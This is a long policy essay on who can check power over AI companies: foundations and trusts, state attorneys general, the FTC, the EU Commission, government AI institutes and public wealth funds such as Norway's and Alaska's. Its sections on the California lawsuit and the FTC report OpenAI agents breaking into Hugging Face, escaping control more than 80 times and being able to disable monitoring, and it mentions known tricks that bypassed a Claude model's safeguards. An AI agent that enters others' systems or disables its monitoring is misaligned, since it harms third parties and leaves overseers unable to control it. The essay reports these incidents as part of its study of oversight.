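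A Danish foundation can also prevail in a dispute with its company's board. In October 2025 the chair of Novo Nordisk and six other directors announced that they would leave, after failing to agree with the foundation about who should sit on the board. Unlike the decision at OpenAI, this one was not reversed within a week. The foundation held most of the votes and had a long-established position, and no rival was offering to hire all the staff. But the foundation's complaint was that the company had responded too slowly as it lost ground in the market for obesity drugs, a complaint many investors shared. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company, which reduced the distance between the two that Hansmann and Thomsen had found useful. The dispute is good evidence that a foundation can replace a board, but it doesn't show what would happen if a foundation told its company to earn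 less.

### Protecting a purpose and proving it

A trust or charity with real control could help with the correction claim, for instance by stopping managers from ending the medical research programme early. It would be less suited to judging whether the programme reached patients. Anthropic's trustees advise its leaders on major decisions, and most of the Foundation's directors also help to run OpenAI, so either body would partly be assessing its own work. The trust also has no general duty to publish its findings, and loops points out that it doesn't have to make any public filings about itself.

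A controlling body is much better placed to act on evidence than to gather it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it needs reliable information to know when it should. Embedded evaluators can uncover problems but have no power to make the company fix them. Transluce's plan to give the committee an uncut report would put evaluators' findings before a body that can act on them, at least for the few models it covers, but the public would still have to rely on the committee's silence as a sign that all is well.

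Delaware law already lets a public benefit corporation commit itself, in its charter or bylaws, to publish its benefit report, measure itself against a third party's standard and obtain outside certification. Anthropic or OpenAI could adopt such a clause without waiting for Congress, and could let Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation choose the certifier. The clause would be more effective if management could not remove it alone, which at Anthropic would depend on whether the founders and employees could still overrule the trust.

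## Can governments check power on which they depend?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's outside evaluators have only the powers that the companies agreed to give them. A government can compel a company to hand over evidence and punish it for breaking the law without the company's agreement, and it can claim to act for everyone who can vote. But governments also tax AI companies, buy their products and sometimes own their shares, so an official who exposes a company may hurt her own government's budget or army.

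### Orders instead of requests

In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI to appear on a set date with records about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation, the subsidiaries, and their directors and employees, which makes it harder for OpenAI to withhold a document on the grounds that a different legal entity holds it. By contrast, Apollo Research's team can interview only employees OpenAI selects.

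Subpoenas can also cover subjects other than safety. In June, 42 state attorneys general jointly demanded OpenAI's records on advertising, user retention, health data and its activities related to children and older people (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Those records could show how OpenAI treats its customers, which none of the embedded evaluators is assigned to study. But a company can respond to a subpoena incompletely, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

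### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. First, Bonta alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. Second, he alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

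In its nuisance claim, California argues that society stands to lose more from unsafe testing than it gains, so a judge may have to weigh the harms against the benefits. That weighing would come closer to judging public benefit than most safety audits do, though it would not cover who gains from ChatGPT.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. With two defendants, it would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of money meant for charity.

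OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office calls these "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that they are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks.

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026, citing CyberScoop). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem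 every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

OpenAI may have given many briefings and still produced few documents. Briefings are a poor substitute because the company chooses what to discuss. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them yet.

Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring of OpenAI's agents. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Myrow adds that outsiders would learn what discovery revealed only if the parties don't settle before trial. A settlement might get Californians safer testing sooner but leave them knowing little more than they do now.

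The suit may also discourage openness. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could conclude that it should publish less. A law that required every developer to report such incidents would reduce this problem by penalizing silence too.

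### Brussels

The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

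By early December these powers were only four months old, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, gives a better idea of how fast it works. It opened proceedings against Elon Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for denying researchers proper access to public data. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. European officials investigating an American company therefore have to consider how the US government might respond.

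The Commission has interests of its own, because it wants to build a European AI industry and plans to help pay for very large AI data centres. The AI Act covers safety, fundamental rights and copyright, but does not require developers to share their gains widely.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began an industry-wide inquiry after the incidents of 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) noted in early November that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

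The inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that works inside both companies (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Somebody should check the evaluators, but answering a demand of that length could take up much of a small nonprofit's time, and METR is one of the few organisations that can contradict the companies from the inside.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The force has ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately, but Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* suggests that its main aim is to advance American leadership in AI. In September, weeks before the FTC demanded the companies' documents, Ferguson told Reuters that logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own. OpenAI has said that its agents took dangerous actions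 "that no human directed". If the FTC's evidence supports OpenAI's account, Ferguson will have to contradict what he told Reuters.

### Who can dismiss the investigator?

Legislatures can protect an agency from political pressure in several ways. Fixed terms stop a new government from replacing all the officials at once. If the government can remove officials only for cause, such as neglect of duty, it can't dismiss one for an unwelcome finding. Legislatures can also give an agency its own income, like the Federal Reserve's, so that nobody can threaten its annual budget.

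The FTC used to have two of these protections. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president must be able to dismiss Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners at will. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the FTC exercises this power when it makes rules and sues companies. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal at will.

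The majority argues that officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters, so an official he can't dismiss isn't accountable to voters either. This is a serious argument about who should set policy, but it is less convincing for findings of fact. A president may want a particular finding, and voters who judge his whole record every four years can't easily punish him for suppressing one report.

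The dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The ruling also casts doubt on similar protections at dozens of other agencies, including those overseeing nuclear power and financial markets. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding protection for the Fed's governors, but the National Law Review considers the constitutional question unresolved. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

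Under the ruling, Congress probably could not protect the heads of the expert AI agency that Wheeler and Baer propose from dismissal by the president, at least if the agency made binding rules. The ruling does not apply to Bonta, whom Californians elected and the president can't dismiss.

### Money, chips and the army

California has a financial interest in leaving OpenAI alone. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the US total, according to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. California also taxes employees' gains when they sell shares, so an investigation that delayed an IPO could unbalance the budget for a year.

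Bonta sued anyway. One likely reason is that Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the official who brings the case doesn't have to balance the budget. But one lawsuit can't show how many other cases officials dropped or never opened.

The federal government is also a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it a reason to want Intel to do well but little control over the company. It also decides which companies get chip subsidies and which may export to China. In the same month as the Intel deal, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. An official who refused such a licence on security grounds would be turning away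 income for the Treasury. Public wealth funds would extend this kind of conflict of interest to many more companies.

Governments also rely on AI companies as suppliers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. That is a good deal for taxpayers in the first year, but an agency that has rebuilt its work around a chatbot may find it hard to stop using it, even if government investigators find problems with the company that makes it.

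### Testing by invitation

Some governments have set up their own laboratories to test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry, and its US equivalent, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither is much like a regulator, because the British institute has no legal power to make developers hand over a model, and CAISI still relied on voluntary agreements with developers in May 2026, as Hatheway (2026) explains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

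| Body | How it gets evidence | What it can impose | Who controls its leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas and court discovery | Nothing alone; can ask a court for orders and penalties | California's voters |
| FTC | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony | Some orders of its own; can sue for more | The president |
| European Commission | Compulsory demands and tests of models | Fines and withdrawal from the market | EU governments and the European Parliament |
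| UK AI Security Institute | Developers' consent | Nothing | British ministers |
| CAISI, as of May 2026 | Developers' consent | Nothing | The president, through the commerce secretary |

Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks bypassed the model's safeguards in most of the cases they tried. The institutes published this in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and neither could have delayed the release.

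Hatheway, a graduate student in technology policy, doubts that CAISI is independent. It describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she argues that it focuses on national security and leaves out concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information. Britain's institute has a similar conflict, because its parent ministry signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and a harsh report on either company would embarrass the minister who signed them. Both agreements covered using AI in public services, and the one with OpenAI also covered possible investment in data centres.

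Political pressure may be easiest to see when a government tests foreign models. CAISI didn't need permission to examine models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. It reported in September 2025 that they lagged behind American models in performance and security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The measurements may be sound, but he would probably have been less enthusiastic about announcing the opposite result.

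### When the state is the power holder

A government that controls compute needs checking as much as a company does. Suppose it takes control of a tenth of the country's AI chips and says it will use them for public purposes. A validator would need the same allocation records as for a company, but the government could classify them and assign the audit to one of its own agencies. A government that owns no chips can still use its powers as a customer and regulator to reward companies that support it and punish those that don't.

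The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic may be an example. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would also restrict military contractors' use of Claude.

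The Pentagon says that an elected government decides how its armed forces use what they buy, within laws that already cover surveillance and weapons. It also says that a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation endangers soldiers. Anthropic says that its models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly.

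Each side won a provisional court ruling. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove illegal retaliation for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The Pentagon's decision to stop buying from Anthropic is easy to defend, since a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Its attempt to make other companies drop Anthropic is harder to explain on security grounds alone, especially as the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours. Sam Altman said that deal reflected similar principles on surveillance and weapons, but it also allowed all lawful uses, so its terms differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic's position is also difficult, because people who approve of its two limits may still not want a private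 company to decide what an elected government can do.

Investigators can expect companies to claim persecution whether or not it is real. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, but such filings list almost every conceivable risk. The FTC's inquiry also covers OpenAI, which makes the inquiry look less like revenge. A government treating two companies differently for the same conduct, or announcing a penalty before giving reasons, would be better evidence of abuse.

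### Dividing the authority

If no single part of government is reliable, each part could take a different share of the work. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes this for AI, drawing on the separation of powers and on federalism, the division of authority between national and state governments. Its scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy and treats authoritarian states as a separate problem. This leaves a large gap, because some of the governments that most need checking are authoritarian.

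Courts are good at forcing companies and officials to produce evidence, and American federal judges serve for life. But a court must wait for someone to sue, considers only the dispute before it and may take years. Judges also face the same shortage of independent experts as other officials.

Legislatures could make agencies harder for one person to control. The Congressional Research Service lists several options that remain after *Slaughter*. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and Congress can take back powers it has delegated, require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. The Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. With a minimum of three, for example, the two commissioners left at the FTC could not have opened an inquiry. A president who wanted to protect a company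 could then block inquiries by leaving seats empty.

State attorneys general are harder for a president to control, and they don't all belong to one party. Alabama's and Florida's are Republicans, and California's is a Democrat. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. But many attorneys general later run for higher office, which gives them a reason to file dramatic lawsuits, and Congress can override state laws. Their mandate is also narrow, since a Florida judge could disrupt a worldwide service most of whose users can't vote in the United States.

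Another division would separate finding facts from acting on them. *Slaughter* leaves Congress some room to protect officials who exercise no executive power. A federal body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep fixed terms and protection from dismissal. If it could also compel companies to hand over evidence, courts might well decide that the president must control it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has a similar constraint. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves for 15 years, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The office would be a natural choice to check how the government uses its own compute.

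Hatheway would add a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and a mix of public and philanthropic money. The institutes could supply expertise that courts and legislatures lack, but they would still need a legal right to examine unreleased models. Bonta can seek inside information without such a network. When he served his subpoena, the California Department of Justice (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward, and an OpenAI employee could do so without first getting the company's approval.

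## Do public wealth funds serve the whole public?

A public wealth fund makes a state part-owner of companies that the state may also need to restrain. The state invests a pool of assets on its people's behalf, and the people receive the gains as public services or cash. Norway has the largest fund, worth about $2.3 trillion, and some American politicians and AI companies have proposed similar funds to share the profits from AI. But Norway's fund has been a less reassuring model since November 2025, when parliament suspended the most important power of the fund's ethical watchdog.

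### Who runs Norway's fund

The Government Pension Fund Global has received Norway's oil and gas revenue since 1996. It holds about $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million inhabitants but makes no direct payments to them. A budget rule ties spending from the fund to its expected real return of about 3% a year, which is enough to cover about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026.

The Norwegian Government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 white paper on the fund describes how responsibilities are divided. Parliament endorses the main decisions, such as holding 70% of the fund in shares. The finance ministry is responsible for the fund on the state's behalf and writes the investment mandate. Norges Bank, the central bank, picks the investments and votes the shares without instructions from the ministry. It has little room to favour particular companies because it must stay close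 to an index of thousands of them. The public can follow much of this through Norges Bank Investment Management, the bank's investment arm, whose website has pages on all investments, votes and excluded companies (*The fund*, 2017).

Since 2004 a Council on Ethics has examined companies in the fund against criteria set by politicians. The criteria cover products, such as tobacco, and conduct, such as serious human rights violations. Under the rules in force just before the suspension, the council invited a company accused of misconduct to comment on a draft recommendation before sending its recommendation to Norges Bank's board. The board made the final decision and usually agreed with the council. Once the fund had sold its shares, the council published its full reasoning. On the council's advice, the bank excluded 88 companies between 2015 and 2025, according to the Council on Ethics' *The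 Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

The council did well on most of the seven tests for a validator. It was weak on access because it could not compel companies to hand over records and had to rely on public sources, hired investigators and whatever companies chose to share. It also looked only for serious wrongs, so a company could satisfy the council and still benefit hardly anyone except its shareholders.

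### The vote of 4 November 2025

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of bulldozers that Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. Some Republican politicians called for punitive tariffs on Norway and visa restrictions on the fund's managers, according to Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*. A larger dispute was probably coming, because the council was also investigating several technology companies over human rights and war, as the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, reminded parliament in October (Dagsavisen's *Stoltenberg om oljefondet*).

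On 4 November parliament asked the government to review the ethical rules. The governing Labour Party won the vote with support from the right, against most of its usual allies. Three days later the Norwegian Ministry of Finance issued temporary rules, described in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The council may still investigate companies, but it now sends its findings to the bank privately and can't recommend exclusions. The bank can't exclude companies on ethical grounds. By mid-October 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments under these rules, according to the Reuters report *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, published by MyJoyOnline.

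Stoltenberg explained to the Financial Times that the government didn't want the fund to have to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel (cited in Dagens PS's *Förslaget*). He argued that leaving the world's largest companies would undermine a fund meant to invest broadly. Technology made up about 32% of the fund's shares in mid-2026, up from about 20% five years earlier (Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026)). Ten companies, most of them American technology giants, account for over 20% of its shares, or more than $320 billion.

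The review committee reported on 15 October 2026. Its proposals, summarised in NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), would let the council assess companies independently but not recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and could exclude it if that failed. The committee would also let the fund buy shares in some nuclear-weapons makers based in allied countries. It wants the bank to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why.

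The council's chair has said he will resign if these changes pass, because they would leave the council powerless (ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026)). Schjerva (2026) argues in the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that the large technology companies may now be largely safe from exclusion. The ministry plans to present its own version in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote around the middle of that year, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

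### Democratic control, or a silenced watchdog?

This was arguably democracy working normally. Politicians had set the criteria, and an elected parliament suspended their use in an open vote. It will vote again after a public consultation. The fund pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending, so the decision to risk some of that money for an ethical principle belongs more to elected representatives than to a council of five. The public might have chosen differently, though. Norsk Folkehjelp's campaign appeal *Appell oljefondsmelding Til hvilken pris* cites a poll in which 73% said the fund should earn a little less if that helped avoid human rights abuses. But "a little" is vague, and respondents didn't have to name a public service to cut.

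The timing is harder to defend, because changing a standard shortly before an awkward finding is due is a warning sign that the power holder controls the standard. An opposition member of parliament accused her colleagues of acting out of fear of Donald Trump, which the government denies.

The suspension also went further than its stated purpose required. Under the old rules, exclusion for misconduct was optional, and on seven occasions between 2015 and 2025 Norges Bank only put a company under observation when the council had recommended excluding it. The bank could therefore have kept its Microsoft shares even if the council had recommended exclusion, though the council's evidence would have been public. Parliament could have suspended exclusions and still let the council publish its findings. That might have angered Washington just as much, and Stoltenberg has said that publishing the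 reasons for divestments creates dilemmas. But avoiding that anger meant the public lost evidence it used to get.

None of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is no sign that the technology companies asked for the suspension. The pressure came from a foreign government and from the size of Norway's own holdings. The committee's chair, Svein Gjedrem, is a former governor of Norges Bank, which would gain authority from his proposals. He may well be right that the bank should choose the remedy, but someone without that history would have made a more convincing case.

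### Alaska's yearly cheque

Alaska gives its residents a more direct reason to watch their fund. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral income in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, hoped that people who received a cheque would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. The state had already quickly spent about $900 million from a 1969 sale of oil leases.

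The dividend partly solves the problem Mancur Olson described, in which each member of the public has too little at stake to act, because many people will vote to protect $1,000. When Alaska asked its voters in 1999 whether the government could use some of the fund's investment earnings, about 83% said no.

Alaskans watch the size of their dividend most closely. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for funding each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends, then made deep cuts to services, including the state university. Payments have varied widely since. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would create a comparable fund for AI, lists payments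 of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

Equal payments reach the whole public, and they matter most to the poor, since $1,000 is 5% of a $20,000 income and 0.5% of a $200,000 income. But a resident can't tell from a smaller cheque whether the fund's managers overpaid for an investment, or whether a company the fund owns is mistreating people abroad. She may prefer not to know, if acting on the answer would reduce next year's payment.

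### How 1MDB lost $4.5 billion

The Malaysian state company 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) shows that calling a fund public does not guarantee that it serves the public. Najib Razak, then prime minister, launched it in 2009 to promote development, and it borrowed most of the money it invested. The US Justice Department says that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. Some of the money paid for a yacht, paintings and a Hollywood film, and about $680 million reached Najib's personal bank accounts.

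Several checks existed on paper. The finance ministry owned 1MDB, but Najib, the person with most to hide, was prime minister, finance minister and chair of the fund's board of advisers. 1MDB replaced its first auditor, a large accounting firm, before that firm had approved any accounts. The next two large firms, KPMG and Deloitte, approved accounts that they later said nobody should rely on. In 2015, as investigators closed in, Najib's government replaced the attorney general. The following year it classified the auditor general's report as a state secret.

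The checks that worked were outside Najib's control. Journalists published leaked documents, prosecutors in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore traced the money, and voters removed his government in 2018. A Malaysian court convicted him in 2020 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary. Norway's arrangement is much safer because different institutions set the fund's mandate, manage its money and judge the ethics of its investments. But parliament has authority over all three, as the events of November 2025 showed.

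### What a transparency score can tell you

The main international standard for public wealth funds is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary rules that a group of countries with such funds agreed on in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. The countries were responding to Western governments' fears that foreign states would use their funds for political ends. Under the principles, a fund should have a clear legal basis, separate its owner from its managers, and publish its accounts and policies. Funds that sign up largely assess themselves, and nobody punishes those that fall short. 1MDB never signed up. The principles were written mainly to reassure the countries where funds invest, rather than to protect the citizens who own the funds.

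Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute, built an independent scoreboard of public wealth funds. He used public information to answer 33 questions about each fund, such as whether it publishes an annual report and whether an outside firm audits it, and converted the answers into a score out of 100. Norway's fund has regularly scored at or near the top.

A low score is a useful warning, because outsiders can't check a fund that publishes nothing. A high score supports much weaker conclusions. The consultancy Global SWF, which runs a newer scoreboard, gave Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund full marks in 2025, although the crown prince chairs the fund and Saudis can't vote him out. Such scores record whether documents and procedures exist, and even 1MDB had audited accounts for several years. Nor can they be used to predict what a government will do when a finding becomes expensive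 to act on. Norway could suspend its ethical exclusions and lose hardly any points on Truman's scoreboard, because most of the questions concern other matters.

### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would give Americans a far larger share of AI companies than Norway's wealth fund holds in any company. The bill would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company without paying for it. Existing shareholders, including many American pension savers and Norway's fund, would keep their shares but own half as much of the business.

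The tax takes half of a company's stock once its yearly sales from AI pass $200 million and nothing below that, so a growing company would have a strong reason to keep its AI sales just under the threshold. The definition of AI covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as large AI models. Conglomerates such as Meta would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, and only the AI business would then be taxed. The Treasury would get half of every class of shares. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's present share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes in it would drop from over 60% to just over 30%.

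Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Newsday. A 5% payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. But paying that much would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

The $7 trillion figure is uncertain, because half the stock is worth that much only if the companies are together worth $14 trillion. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion, so chipmakers and cloud companies would have to make up most of the rest. The tax would also not cover whatever part of Alphabet's and Meta's value lies outside AI.

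Turning the shares into cash would be difficult too. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its stock. If the commission never sold any, the $350 billion would have to come from dividends. Other shareholders own the other half of the stock, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 combined. Congress would also have to approve the money every year, much as Alaska's legislature does, and the amount could become just as contentious.

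### Seven commissioners and their votes

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders from both chambers, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, could hold no stake in the companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving the commission before working for one. That restriction is much stricter than any at Anthropic's trust, where a trustee moved straight into a senior job at the company.

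The commission would also choose as many directors of each company as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so hurt the other shareholders. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the directors would have about as much discretion as directors of Delaware public benefit corporations.

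The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could see how it had used its power, but they would learn less about its reasons. Its yearly report on the directors' work would omit the companies' confidential information, which probably includes most of the evidence about safety and the use of compute. The fund would therefore act as an owner, not a validator. The bill has no counterpart to Norway's Council on Ethics, so no independent body would be assigned to examine how well the commission served the public.

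The commission's independence may not survive either. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for cause. The same wording protected members of the Federal Trade Commission until *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided less than two weeks after Sanders presented his bill. A court might treat the commission differently because it would vote shares rather than make rules, but it would sit inside the Treasury and have power over some of the largest companies in the world. If the president could dismiss its members at will, he could in effect direct half the votes at every leading AI company. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies' conduct, but a president could still press each company separately to help his allies.

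### OpenAI's offer and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders presented his bill. Its fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to them. Anthropic has endorsed similar ideas. The disagreement is mostly about size and control. According to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported the principle but not a 50% stake. The Financial Times, as cited by Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that Altman has suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI. A 5% stake in Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would be worth about $48 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $140 per American. It would give the government very little influence over the company.

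Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, a company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large relative to the world economy, but its ownership would not change. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company with profits of $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion, and one with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

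The idea has two attractions. A promise should be easier to obtain now than later, because it costs a company almost nothing while nobody knows which company will win. The money could also go to people anywhere, including those outside the US who may lose their jobs to AI, whereas the funds that Sanders and OpenAI propose would pay only Americans.

Its weakness is that it relies on the company keeping its word once the sums are huge. OpenAI has already dropped one promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to its charity. Its reorganisation in October 2025 replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, before profits had come anywhere near the caps. The charity received a large stake in exchange, but the episode suggests that a promise about distant profits needs an outsider with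 the legal power to enforce it.

### Living off the companies you regulate

Some of the sharpest critics of public stakes in AI companies also want those companies to serve the public. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns that a government with a stake in a company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, academics who write about technology, argue that public ownership would make it easier for companies to influence the government. The journalist Brad Stone suspects that this may be one reason AI executives are so willing to offer their stock.

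The figures in Bernie Sanders's plan illustrate the pressure. If a strict safety law cut the value of the companies by 20%, the yearly payout would fall from $350 billion to $280 billion, or by about $200 for every American. The public would also bear half of a $1 billion fine through the lower value of its shares. Alaska's politics suggest that voters would notice the smaller cheque long before they noticed that the models were safer. Sanders says the public can't lose money even if the bubble bursts. That is true in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who had come to rely on the payment might still see a cut as a loss.

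He answers that the purpose of owning the shares is to have the votes. In his view, a government that takes 5% of the profits has let the companies buy it off, while one with half the votes can block decisions that hurt people. Norway's experience is consistent with his argument. It has only a small minority stake in each large technology company, so its strongest response to misconduct is to sell, and selling Microsoft would have been expensive. A commission with half the votes could order Microsoft's AI business to change without selling its shares.

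But control wouldn't remove the dependence. The same commission would have to choose between a safer company and a larger payout, under a president and a Congress that both wanted the larger payout. Norway has no comparable control over American technology companies and sends its citizens no cheques, yet before its watchdog reached the largest companies, parliament stopped it from recommending sales.

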